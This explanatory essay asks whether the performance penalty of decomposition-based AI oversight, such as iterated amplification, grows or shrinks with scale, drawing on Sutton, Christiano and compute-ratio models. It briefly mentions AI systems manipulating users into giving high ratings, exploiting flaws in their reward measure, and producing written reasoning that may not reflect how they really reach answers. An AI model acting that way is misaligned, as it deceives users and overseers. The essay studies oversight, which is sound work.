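# Does the cost of human-structured decomposition in AI oversight grow or shrink with scale?

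## Iterated amplification, the bitter lesson and the question they raise

Decomposition-based oversight means supervising an AI system through small subtasks or steps that people can understand, instead of through its final results alone. The usual alternative, end-to-end training, adjusts a whole system until it scores well on a final result, without constraining how it does so. The question is whether decomposition performs worse or needs more computing power than end-to-end training, and whether any such disadvantage grows or shrinks with scale. Scale here means the size of a model and the amount of computation used to train it.

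People consider accepting such a cost because some results are hard to judge. A program can keep score in a game of Go, and a person can tell whether a photograph shows a cat. But nobody can tell at a glance which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and the evidence from building one takes years. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". Developers often fall back on a proxy for these tasks, such as user-reported satisfaction, and a system that optimizes it hard enough may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

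At OpenAI, the three researchers proposed a remedy based on decomposition, which means dividing a task into smaller tasks that people can understand and judge separately. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, uses the example of defending a network of servers and routers. The whole job is too big for anyone to supervise, but a person can split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact, and keep splitting until the question is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers plan to use the same idea to break any question that is too hard to supervise directly into questions that they hypothesise people can supervise.

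### How iterated amplification works

The method needs a person, H, and a model, X, that is learning to answer questions. One round runs like this:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H and X repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer, A.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A). It learns to predict A straight from Q, without the subquestions in between.

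Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and copies of X. X learns to imitate this team, which includes X itself. At first X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. X soon learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X. As X learns those harder answers too, the team improves again and gives X better answers to imitate. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

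Even a poor split can work. If ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than a single copy, the single copy can still learn from them. H also needs to answer only some of the training questions. A second model, H′, learns from records of H's decisions how to pose subquestions and combine answers, then produces the training data in H's place. Because H′ learns only to split and combine, it should need far fewer examples than a model learning the whole task.

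AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, uses a similar loop. A search finds better moves than the program's neural network would pick by itself, and the network then learns to pick those moves directly. The rules of Go determine who has won, but iterated amplification has no outside test of whether A is right, so the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H divides questions and weighs the replies. Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the hope that the resulting system will stay aligned with its user's interests and still reach state-of-the-art performance. If it does, oversight would not reduce the system's performance in use.

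### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems with known solutions. X had to apply a permutation many times, work out the value of a variable from a chain of assignments, sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the shortest path between two points in a network, and find the root of a tree.

The permutation task shows what a decomposition looks like here. A permutation σ shuffles 64 items, and the question is where item x lands after up to 64 shuffles. The rule for an even number of shuffles is

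σ^{2k}(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)),

and an odd number takes one extra shuffle. To find where x lands after 40 shuffles, the decomposer asks where it lands after 20, and then where *that* item lands after another 20. Only single shuffles come from a direct lookup. Anyone who followed the rule all the way down would end up doing 40 separate lookups, and each further level of splitting roughly doubles the number. Once X has learned where items land after 20 shuffles, two questions are enough.

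A hard-coded algorithm, rather than a person, played H and split each question correctly. For comparison, the researchers trained models by ordinary supervised learning on the true answers, which stands in for end-to-end training.

Iterated amplification solved all five tasks, using modestly more training steps than supervised learning and about twice the computation per question. Each training answer took between three and ten calls to both X and H′, and the researchers then trained X on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as training on them. The factor of two depends on these settings and would be higher for a task that needed hundreds of calls per answer, unless X could learn more from each answer.

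Supervised learning, however, needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 calls to the decomposer (for chains of assignments) and 24,000 (for shortest paths). In a real application this input would come from a person, and amplification needed roughly a thousandth as much of it. Christiano and colleagues expect the numbers to be much larger on realistic tasks, where imitating H might take a high-quality language model. They still expect amplification to need less human input, because splitting a problem is easier than solving it without help. Which method was more economical therefore depends on whether computation or human effort is scarcer.

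The comparison also puts amplification at a disadvantage, because supervised learning used the true answers, while amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has them. OpenAI described the aim as matching supervised learning with less information, and by that standard the experiment succeeded.

The experiment gives no trend, though. The problems grew from 8 items to 64 during training, but X stayed the same size. A single measurement of about two does not show whether the figure would be one and a half or twenty for a model a thousand times larger. The paper also states plainly that the experiment did not test whether people can split real problems.

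After training, Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition. X answers each question by itself and may use a method quite unlike H's, including shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues call this flexibility important because solving the pieces independently can be "much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". Human structure shapes the answers X learns from but need not survive in the finished system. A fixed pipeline, in which separate model calls carry out a sequence of subtasks that people laid down, keeps that structure and any resulting inefficiency every time it runs. However, once X solves problems in its own way, a person who could follow every step of the training procedure may be unable to follow how X reaches its answers.

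### What people supervise, and what it costs

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome supervision as feedback on the final result and process supervision as feedback on each step of the reasoning, including the last. If a model makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out, outcome supervision rewards the solution because the final answer is correct. Process supervision marks the first wrong step, but someone has to understand the solution well enough to find it.

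Many systems mix the two, which is why Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) treats them as ends of a range. Iterated amplification also mixes them. X gets feedback only on its answers, as in outcome supervision, but the answers it learns from can be trusted only because of the process that produced them.

The alignment tax is whatever performance, money or time developers lose by making a system safer, by any method. In the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike separates lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and delay before release. He suggests measuring lost performance in a common unit, the percentage of extra computation the safer model needs at use to match the unaligned model's performance. If a developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, developers have no reason to deploy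 the unaligned system if the tax is zero, while the maximum tax eliminates all performance.

The competitiveness penalty, or simply the penalty, is the part of this tax that comes from using decomposition-based oversight instead of end-to-end training. How large a penalty is acceptable depends on the use. Leike thinks that 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling a language model, because its customers can switch easily. He thinks a tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research, which don't have to compete for customers. A penalty that doubles with every generation of models would soon exceed even that, whereas one that shrinks might become acceptable in the market too.

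A method can be uncompetitive for reasons other than the computation it needs. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A method has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system, assuming the procedure works, can do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. The doubled computation of 2018 is relevant to training competitiveness. The toy tasks provide very little evidence about performance competitiveness, because each came with a decomposition that was known to work.

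Hubinger applied both tests to the version of amplification in which X imitates the team's answers. He expected training to be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. He thought performance would depend on whether people can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones. With unlimited training, the method approaches a vast tree of people consulting one another. If hard problems need flashes of insight that such a tree cannot reproduce, more training will only bring X closer to a team that cannot solve them.

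That condition can fail. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a test in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. Splitting the task preserved what a conversation was about but lost the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Which tasks can be usefully divided is still an open problem.

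### Sutton's essay

The suspicion that human structure gets *more* expensive with scale owes most to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods which exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. He sets out the history in four steps:

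1. Researchers try to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run it reaches a plateau, and even holds up further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The falling price of computation drives the pattern. The amount available hardly changes during one research project, so human knowledge looks like one of the few ways to do better. Over a somewhat longer period it grows enormously, and methods that can use the extra computation overtake those that cannot. Sutton allows that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice. Time spent on one leaves less for the other, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

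His first case is chess, where most researchers had pursued methods that drew on human understanding of the game. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with massive, deep search. *Computer Chess and Search*, a survey from 1991, describes an earlier championship playoff that the program Belle won against a rival that searched more selectively. The result was perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge, but AI researchers were still slow to accept this a decade later.

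Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, credit its parallel hardware and search, but also a complex evaluation function, which scores positions, and a database of grandmaster games. Both contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. So Deep Blue is good evidence against using knowledge as a *substitute* for search, but much weaker evidence that knowledge does harm when the search can still scale.

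Sutton draws a moral that applies beyond chess, that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". Anna Rogers, in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a soft reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a hard one, that scale is all anyone needs. She also asks whose knowledge is at issue, since Sutton wrote about what researchers build into their systems, while language models take in the knowledge of everyone whose text they train on. Sutton himself is undecided about language models. In Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

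His essay does not discuss oversight, so it applies to iterated amplification only if a person's way of dividing a question counts as knowledge of the kind that researchers build in. Ought, which favours process supervision, accepts much of the analogy and calls the history of machine learning "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". If the analogy holds, the penalty should grow as computation gets cheaper. The rival view is that language models already learn human ways of reasoning from text, so the penalty for working in human-sized steps should shrink as they improve.

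## Why the penalty might grow with scale, and why it might shrink

The simplest argument for a growing penalty is Sutton's reading of AI history applied to oversight. Computing power gets cheaper every year, while the number of people who can write good subquestions or judge the answers hardly changes. If a decomposition-based system depends on these people, extra computation will help it less than it helps a system that learns from results alone, so the gap between the two will widen.

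This argument is weakest in assuming that people must contribute more as systems grow. Iterated amplification is partly meant to avoid that. A second model learns from records of a person's decisions and then makes most of the decisions itself, so the same human decisions might be enough for a much larger system.

A stronger version of the argument concerns how much a person can understand at once. Let *s* be the largest step a person can judge, and let *b* be the size of the steps a model takes after end-to-end training. The supervised system then needs about *b/s* steps for each step the end-to-end model takes. Human understanding limits *s*, so if *b* grows with scale, the ratio grows too. This simplifies real tasks, where people can sometimes judge the result of a long step without following it. The argument depends on larger models finding useful steps that people cannot judge unless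 someone breaks them down.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give reasons to expect such moves. David Silver led the development of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, and the essay argues that AI in general will go the same way. It rests on three premises:

1. Human data are running out. Developers have used most of the high-quality text that could improve a strong model, or soon will have, and no existing text contains the theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet.
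2. Human judgement limits performance. When an expert rates an action before seeing its consequences, the system cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues.
3. Human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought. A system that learns how to think from experience could find a better one, perhaps using continuous quantities in place of words.

Silver and Sutton conclude that the largest gains will come from agents that learn by acting and observing what happens. They use the history of physics to illustrate the danger of imitating human reasoning. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People got beyond each set of ideas by testing it against the world.

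The second premise bears most directly on oversight. Ought describes two hypothetical business advisers. The process-based one imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, while the outcome-based one learns from business returns. If a good decision looks bad beforehand, only the outcome-based adviser can learn it. A supervisor with AI tools may overlook fewer such decisions, but as models get better at finding them, more is lost to the supervisor's blind spots.

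This reasoning depends on getting a usable signal from the world. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof checker, which reliably checks every attempt. Silver and Sutton list many other signals, including exam results, profits, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. They also admit that physical consequences take time to appear, as in trials of a new drug.

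Developers want decomposition mainly for tasks where the signal is slow or missing. According to Ought, collecting outcome data for policy decisions or forecasts over several decades is somewhere between expensive and impossible. The argument from experience therefore implies that the penalty grows fastest where people need decomposition least. The penalty could still grow in other fields if a model that learns to reason on checkable problems can apply that skill to problems nobody can check.

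Silver and Sutton still give people a role. A user could ask for help getting fit, and the system could build its own reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, then change how it weighs them if the user was dissatisfied. But the user judges only the results and never looks at the reasoning. They accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

### Optimizing through the pieces

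Ought favours process supervision, but in 2022 it also gave one of the clearest arguments for expecting outcome-based optimization to win out. Suppose each part of a system does a job that people can understand. If developers then adjust all the parts together to raise a single measure of overall performance, the score goes up, but the parts drift from their original jobs until nobody can interpret them separately. Ought calls outcome-based optimization an attractor, meaning a state that systems tend to slide into.

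MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, shows what a system can look like at the end of that slide. One of its networks encodes the position, a second predicts how a move changes it, and a third estimates who is winning and suggests a move. DeepMind trained all three together to maximize reward, so the signals passing between them need not correspond to anything a player would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of the game.

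The core of the argument fits in one line. Let M(θ) be the score of a system with settings θ, and let D be the collection of settings that leave every part with an understandable job. Then

max M(θ) over all θ ≥ max M(θ) over θ in D,

because the search on the left includes everything in the search on the right. This is hard to dispute, but it implies very little about scale. The difference could be tiny, and it could stay the same however much computation developers use.

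The inequality also compares the best possible settings, which training may not find. A good decomposition rules out many bad designs, so with limited data or computation, a search confined to D may find a better system than an unrestricted search. The argument that the penalty grows must therefore also assume that extra computation helps the wider search more than the narrower one. Sutton's examples support this assumption about how training behaves, but the inequality does not imply it. A system that learns to exploit flaws in the measure M can also score higher and still do the job worse.

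Ought thought that decomposition might be an attractor as well, because an advanced system could protect its own structure. One part might propose changing some weights simply because the change improves results. Another part would review the proposal, find that it blurs a component's role, and reject it. Ought conceded that this works only within individual systems, and only if there is a fairly clear line between components with their own role and those without one.

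Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the proposal, asked why the people maintaining a system would give it such a rule when they face strong pressure to improve the outcome. The objection is serious because competition weakens the owners' reasons for wanting the structure that self-protection can preserve. Another commenter suggested that owners have a selfish reason to care, since a system tuned to one measure on one set of training data may misbehave when conditions change. Laws could also give them a reason, and Ought mentions rules on algorithmic transparency as a possible model.

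Vendrov thought decomposed systems were more likely to win on cost. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images straight into motor commands, or it could connect a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose movement network, with a shared description of objects in between. The second design is probably much cheaper, because many companies can share the cost of training each part. This advantage holds only while training costs more than running the finished system. Each network is also still opaque inside. But the example does show that companies could choose a decomposed system even if it performs slightly worse.

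### Thinking that does not divide

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who devised iterated amplification, offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He listed several obstacles that he thought might make it fail, including the possibility that some important parts of thinking are both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to break up safely.

One respondent gave creative insight as an example. Someone works on a problem for months or years, and then a solution appears, apparently from nowhere. They cannot observe the mental search that produced it, so they cannot write it down as a series of subquestions. Christiano replied that he was trying to match systems built by reinforcement learning or AlphaZero-style planning. He said that copying human expertise raised different problems, and he doubted that all of them had clean answers.

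If valuable work depends on this kind of thinking, the decomposed system will hit the limit Hubinger feared, and the penalty will grow as long as the end-to-end system keeps improving.

The argument needs both of Christiano's conditions to hold for the same skill, and the first is less certain than it seemed in 2018. Language models learn a great deal from human text that its writers could not have explained. For example, a model can pick up a translator's feel for a phrase without anyone breaking it into parts. Safety is the harder condition, because a supervisor who cannot examine a hunch must accept or reject it whole. Nobody has shown how much important work depends on such hunches, or whether that share rises as tasks get harder.

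### When the decomposer improves too

The case for a shrinking penalty starts from a remark of Ought's, that dividing a task is itself just another subtask. A designer can lay down the steps in advance, but a capable system can also work them out as it goes. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Language models learn from text how people reason and organise work.
2. Better models do this better, so they split tasks more sensibly and make fewer mistakes in combining the results.
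3. The steps resemble human ones, so people can still judge them.
4. Each improvement in the model therefore also improves the decomposed system, and the cost of working in steps falls.

The second premise is plausible but not enough to establish the conclusion. A model that has become better at splitting a problem has probably also become better at solving it whole. The penalty shrinks only if the model's ability to split problems improves faster than its ability to solve them whole.

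Whether the penalty grows or shrinks also depends on which tasks are measured. A problem that took one model twenty steps may take its successor a single step, which leaves nothing to divide and so no penalty. People then give the successor harder problems, which it does have to divide. The penalty could therefore fall steadily on any fixed set of problems while staying level, or even growing, on the hardest problems that models can solve at the time.

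In 2023 Christiano made a broader case for language model agents, which plan, use tools and act over many steps. He described them as systems built from parts whose tasks and interfaces people can understand. Models already performed better when they wrote out their reasoning, divided problems and imitated the way people use tools, and he expected these gains to grow. Such an agent can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model. That reduces reliance on end-to-end optimization, which he considered the main source of danger.

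The leading advocate of decomposition was far from sure that the penalty would be small. He thought that training a model only to copy human-like steps would probably reduce performance too much. He preferred to have an overseer reward each action on its merits, without waiting to see its outcome. He roughly estimated that this would cut the chance of a fatal competitive disadvantage by about 30% compared with imitation alone, but he still saw a good chance that developers would need to take outcomes into account.

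### Why models might keep to human language

Fabien Roger offers a reason why powerful systems might reason in readable steps without anyone forcing them to. In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023), he considers the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks and puts forward three hypotheses:

1. These systems will have language models at their core.
2. Their models will be unable to find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network and produces one token (a word or part of a word).
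3. They will solve complex tasks by writing English text.

Roger gave the hypotheses a probability of about 20%, assuming that such systems arrive before 2030.

His reasoning depends on serial steps, calculations that must happen one after another. A transformer, the standard design for language models, can perform roughly as many serial steps in one forward pass as it has layers, L. If it writes T tokens and reads each one back before producing the next, the maximum rises to L × T. Most tokens contribute nothing useful to the calculation, but even if only one in ten does, writing 4,000 tokens gives the model 400 times as many useful steps as a single pass.

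A different design could pass richer signals than words from one step to the next, but Roger doubts that it would compete. Training on text has already taught the model to reason in English, so it needs little further training to benefit from written reasoning. To use the richer signals, the model would have to develop a private language by trial and error, with a reward arriving only after thousands of steps. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a related explanation of why people can follow the written reasoning: a model that learns to predict human text should come to use words in much the same senses as people.

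Roger agrees with Silver and Sutton that human language is far from the best medium for thought, but they differ over how easily a model can leave it. English can remain the better choice as long as developing a better language takes more resources than it is worth. Those resources are largely computation, so the relative burden should fall as computation gets cheaper. Roger acknowledges that if reinforcement learning turns out to be much more powerful than he expects, models could develop a language that outperforms English, and their written reasoning could become completely opaque. His argument therefore supports expecting a small penalty only up to some level of computation.

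It also covers less than decomposition-based oversight requires. A person may be able to read every sentence of a long piece of reasoning and still be unable to judge whether the twentieth step is sound without considering the whole. Supervising the steps separately may require a different way of working, which could carry its own penalty.

### Can human knowledge keep paying off?

The case for shrinkage depends on the assumption that human knowledge can remain useful as computation grows. Anna Rogers defends it by contrasting language with games. A Go program can generate as much data as it needs by playing against itself, but somebody has to write text, and a model that writes it draws on the human knowledge it started with. She argues that scaling has made language models *more* dependent on handcrafted knowledge. Developers now select training data to suit particular benchmarks, which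 she likens to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. She thinks the dependence is permanent where human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model.

Sutton accepts part of this. In Patel's interview, he agreed that language models improve as people put more knowledge into them, but he considers that typical of the early stage of a bitter lesson. When Patel suggested that a model could learn first from text and then from experience, Sutton said this was possible in principle, but that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this happens because people get locked into their first approach. He has since co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake".

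In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask objects that learning everything from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation, because a system that ignored human knowledge would have to rediscover what evolution and culture have already worked out. This is a good reason to begin with human text, but doing so reduces the computation needed mostly at the start. Trask's argument doesn't show that human methods will remain the best ones after a system has learned them.

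A model could learn everything it knows from human text and still do best when nobody tells it how to divide a problem. So Anna Rogers's and Trask's arguments support a shrinking penalty only if the steps people can check are close to the steps the model would have taken anyway. One could also reply to Sutton that the bitter lesson is about where ability comes from, not how people judge it. Rogers mentions a similar reading, in which researchers still define problems and evaluate solutions.

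### A disagreement from 2023

Oliver Habryka, who leads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, challenged Christiano's account of language model agents in a comment soon after it appeared. He said that dividing tasks into understandable parts improved performance on almost nothing at the time, and that AutoGPT, an early agent that took this approach, did not work. He distinguished prompts that help a model think from true decomposition, in which a separate process solves a subproblem and passes back the result, and he asked for examples of the latter. Someone suggested Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent with several distinct components, and Habryka agreed that it was a good example.

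Habryka predicted more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and training that moves planning inside the model, where people cannot read it. He suggested a bet on how much of models' ability would come from dividing tasks transparently.

Christiano was happy to bet if he and Habryka could make the question precise, but the exchange ended without terms. He expected the gaps to widen between a model's immediate answers, its answers after written reasoning and its answers with tools. He gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among parts that each see only some of the context would help about as much as written reasoning does. He guessed that end-to-end optimization would make at most a marginal difference to performance, and that models trained that way would keep using steps that at least look understandable. Habryka expected written reasoning to become a less faithful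 record of how models reach their answers.

Habryka was right about the direction of training. DeepSeek trained a model to solve problems by rewarding it for success instead of teaching it a method, and Silver and Sutton cite this work and AlphaProof as early signs of the shift they predict. Reinforcement learning on outcomes has since become a standard part of training leading models. It has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, so Christiano's guess that the difference would be marginal now looks wrong.

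Christiano's other forecasts have done better. Written reasoning and tools matter more than they did in 2023, and models trained on outcomes still write much of their reasoning in ordinary language. But that reasoning may not show how a model really reaches its answer, and readability alone does not settle that question in his favour.

It also doesn't show that the penalty is small. Developers trained these models on results and got readable steps largely as a by-product. A system in which people judge the steps now has to compete with a much stronger end-to-end system than the one Christiano had in mind.

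### A penalty that falls and then rises

Both sides could be right at different scales. While a model is worse than people at a task, human reasoning contains better methods than the model would find by itself. Learning those methods improves its work and makes its steps easier for people to judge, so the penalty shrinks. Once the model has learned what human text can teach it, further progress has to come from experience, and Silver and Sutton's premises start to apply. The model then finds moves that no person would have made, and the penalty for holding it to human-sized steps grows as it improves.

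This third prediction is compatible with the main premises of both arguments. AlphaProof's history is consistent with it, since AlphaProof began with human proofs and then learned to prove theorems very differently from human mathematicians. But that history doesn't include a measurement of the penalty that human-sized steps would have imposed.

The turning point would probably come at different times in different fields. Mathematics and programming should reach it early, because computers can check many results and a model can practise without waiting for people. Law and public policy should reach it much later, if at all, because so much of the subject is human knowledge and reliable outcomes take years.

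Better oversight could also delay or prevent the rise in the penalty. Iterated amplification lets the model help the human supervisor, so the largest step the supervisor can judge may grow as the model does. If that step size keeps pace with the steps an end-to-end system takes, the penalty need not rise, even above human level. The method depends on assistance this good, and we cannot conclude from the arguments alone that it will provide it.

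A falling penalty would therefore be ambiguous if it were measured only in models that are worse than people at the task. It might keep falling, or it might start to rise once models surpass the people whose reasoning they learned. To find out which, researchers would have to track the penalty on tasks where models already outperform those people.

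## Turning the penalty into a number that can be followed across scale

Tracking the penalty from small models to large ones requires a unit that keeps its meaning as the models improve. Benchmark scores, the usual way to compare AI systems, don't provide one. Suppose an end-to-end system scores 70% on a test and a decomposed system scores 65%. A generation later, they score 97% and 95%. The penalty has shrunk from five percentage points to two, but it has grown in terms of relative mistakes, because the decomposed system used to make 17% more mistakes than the end-to-end system and now makes 67% more.

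Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains why neither figure settles the matter. Benchmark scores are useful for ranking systems but don't reliably measure how far apart they are. Someone who gets six questions right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. Scores also leave little room to show differences near zero and 100%, and the value of an extra point depends on the job. An autopilot may be useless until it is right almost every time, whereas a system that searches for scientific breakthroughs could be valuable even if it rarely succeeds.

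Researchers can avoid much of this problem by fixing a score and measuring how much more computation the decomposed system needs to reach it. They then only have to know when two systems perform equally well. Stretching one part of the scoring scale and squeezing another would change a gap in points, but equal scores would stay equal. The choice of test still matters, because two systems can do equally well on exam questions while one is worse at research. A test on which both score nearly 100% also can't show how they compare on harder work.

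### The compute ratio

Let C be the training computation of an end-to-end system, and let C′ be the training computation that a decomposed system needs to match its performance. The compute ratio is

T = C′/C.

A ratio of 1 means no penalty, 2 means the decomposed system needs twice as much computation, and anything below 1 means decomposition saves computation. The 2018 amplification experiment gave a ratio of about 2 at a single scale. In this section, scale means training computation, because the dispute over the bitter lesson is about how T changes as C grows.

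Error often falls as a power of computation, which means that every tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by the same percentage. Suppose both systems behave like this:

end-to-end error = a·C^(−α)

decomposed error = b·C^(−β)

Here *a* and *b* are the errors at C = 1, which can stand for the smallest experiment anyone runs. The exponents α and β measure how quickly the errors fall. These errors include only the loss that more training could remove. Every language model also has some loss that training cannot remove, because real text is partly unpredictable, and researchers normally subtract it first.

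The decomposed system matches the end-to-end system when

b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α).

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

T(C) = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β − 1).

The direction of the trend in T depends only on the exponents. T grows with scale if β is below α, stays constant if they are equal, and shrinks if β is above α. The starting errors affect the size of T but not whether it grows or shrinks, so a decomposed system can start with a much lower error and still do worse at larger scale.

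### Offset, slope and ceiling

The penalty can take three forms, which the following invented examples illustrate. All three set *a* to 1 and α to 0.05.

An *offset* is a constant multiple of computation. Suppose both exponents are 0.05 and the decomposed system starts with 10% more error, so b = 1.1a. Then T is 1.1^20, or about 6.7, at every scale. The gap between the two errors shrinks from 0.10 at C = 1 to 0.04 at C = 10^8 because both errors fall to about 40% of their original size. Plotting that gap would make the penalty appear to be disappearing, even though the decomposed system would still need almost seven times the computation to reach the same error.

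A *slope* is a difference in how fast the two systems improve. Let β be 0.04, and let T be 0.1 at C = 1, so the decomposed system starts out needing a tenth of the computation. The exponent α/β − 1 is then 0.25, so T grows by a factor of 10 each time C grows by a factor of 10,000. The two systems need equal computation at C = 10^4, and the decomposed one needs ten times as much at C = 10^8. A developer who ran only small experiments would have recommended decomposition because it needed less computation.

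A *ceiling* is a level of performance that no amount of computation can exceed. Suppose the decomposed system's error is 0.4 + 0.5·C^(−0.05). This starts lower than the end-to-end error but never falls to 0.4, however large C gets. The end-to-end system reaches 0.4 at a C of about 9 × 10^7, and from that point on T is infinite.

| End-to-end computation, C | T with an offset | T with a slope | T with a ceiling |
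|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 10^2 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| 10^4 | 6.7 | 1 | 510 |
| 10^6 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 75 million |
| 10^8 | 6.7 | 10 | infinite |

On logarithmic axes, the offset is a flat line and the slope is a straight rising line. The ceiling is a curve that keeps getting steeper, but over a short range it could easily be mistaken for a slope.

Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, an early essay from Christiano's blog, illustrates a ceiling with a car that learns to drive by copying a person. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car will too, however good its learning system becomes. A car that learned from the goals of driving could brake at once. Christiano was relaxed about small offsets, writing that a technique that made future AI systems 1% harder to deploy "would seem great". He worried about techniques whose extra work is large compared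 with AI research as a whole.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike uses a calculation to explain why he tolerates a large tax on alignment research. If the alignment research for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a 1,000% tax raises that cost to only 11%. A 1,000% tax corresponds to a compute ratio T of 11. If T rose elevenfold again with the next generation, to 121, the same research would cost more than developing the model.

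The formula also shows how precise the measurements need to be. In the offset example, the power 1/β is 20, so small errors in *b* become large errors in T. If the decomposed system started with 8% more error instead of 10%, T would be 4.7, and with 12% more it would be 9.6. The trend in T is even harder to measure. Suppose α is exactly 0.05 and researchers estimate β as 0.05 ± 0.002. They could not tell whether T halves or doubles between C = 1 and C = 10^8.

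### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers already use ratios of this kind to compare training methods. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as giving it a web browser or asking it to think step by step. Different papers tested these on different benchmarks, and nobody could say whether ten points in mathematics was worth more than ten points in general knowledge. They converted each result into a compute-equivalent gain:

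1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computation C.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement added.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that would reach this higher performance without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improvement is decomposition, the compute-equivalent gain is 1/T, because it expresses a saving where T expresses a cost.

One of their estimates directly concerns oversight by a verifier, a second model that rates candidate solutions. On a mathematics benchmark, training the verifier with process supervision instead of outcome supervision improved performance about as much as using eight times the training computation would. This corresponds to a T of about one eighth, a bonus for decomposition. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in individual estimates, and calculated each gain only at the scale of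 the original paper, leaving open how the gains change with training computation.

Their survey also shows why a ratio of training computation isn't enough to measure the penalty. On a programming benchmark, a system that hands subtasks to copies of itself gained the equivalent of more than ten times the training computation, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. For a company with millions of users, that running cost might outweigh the gain. A full account of the penalty would therefore include the computation needed to run the system. It would also include any human labour, which neither ratio measures.

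In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treated the gain as a function of computation instead of a single number, which is the step that matters most here. They compared transformers of up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

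If the transformer stands in for the end-to-end system, the formula for T implies that the LSTM's handicap grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in computation. The measurements show the same growth, with the LSTM needing 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By contrast, a set of later improvements to the transformer barely changed the exponent, so they were close to a pure offset. Both forms therefore occur in real training methods. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a gain that varies with scale has to be measured at many scales, while one is enough for a constant gain.

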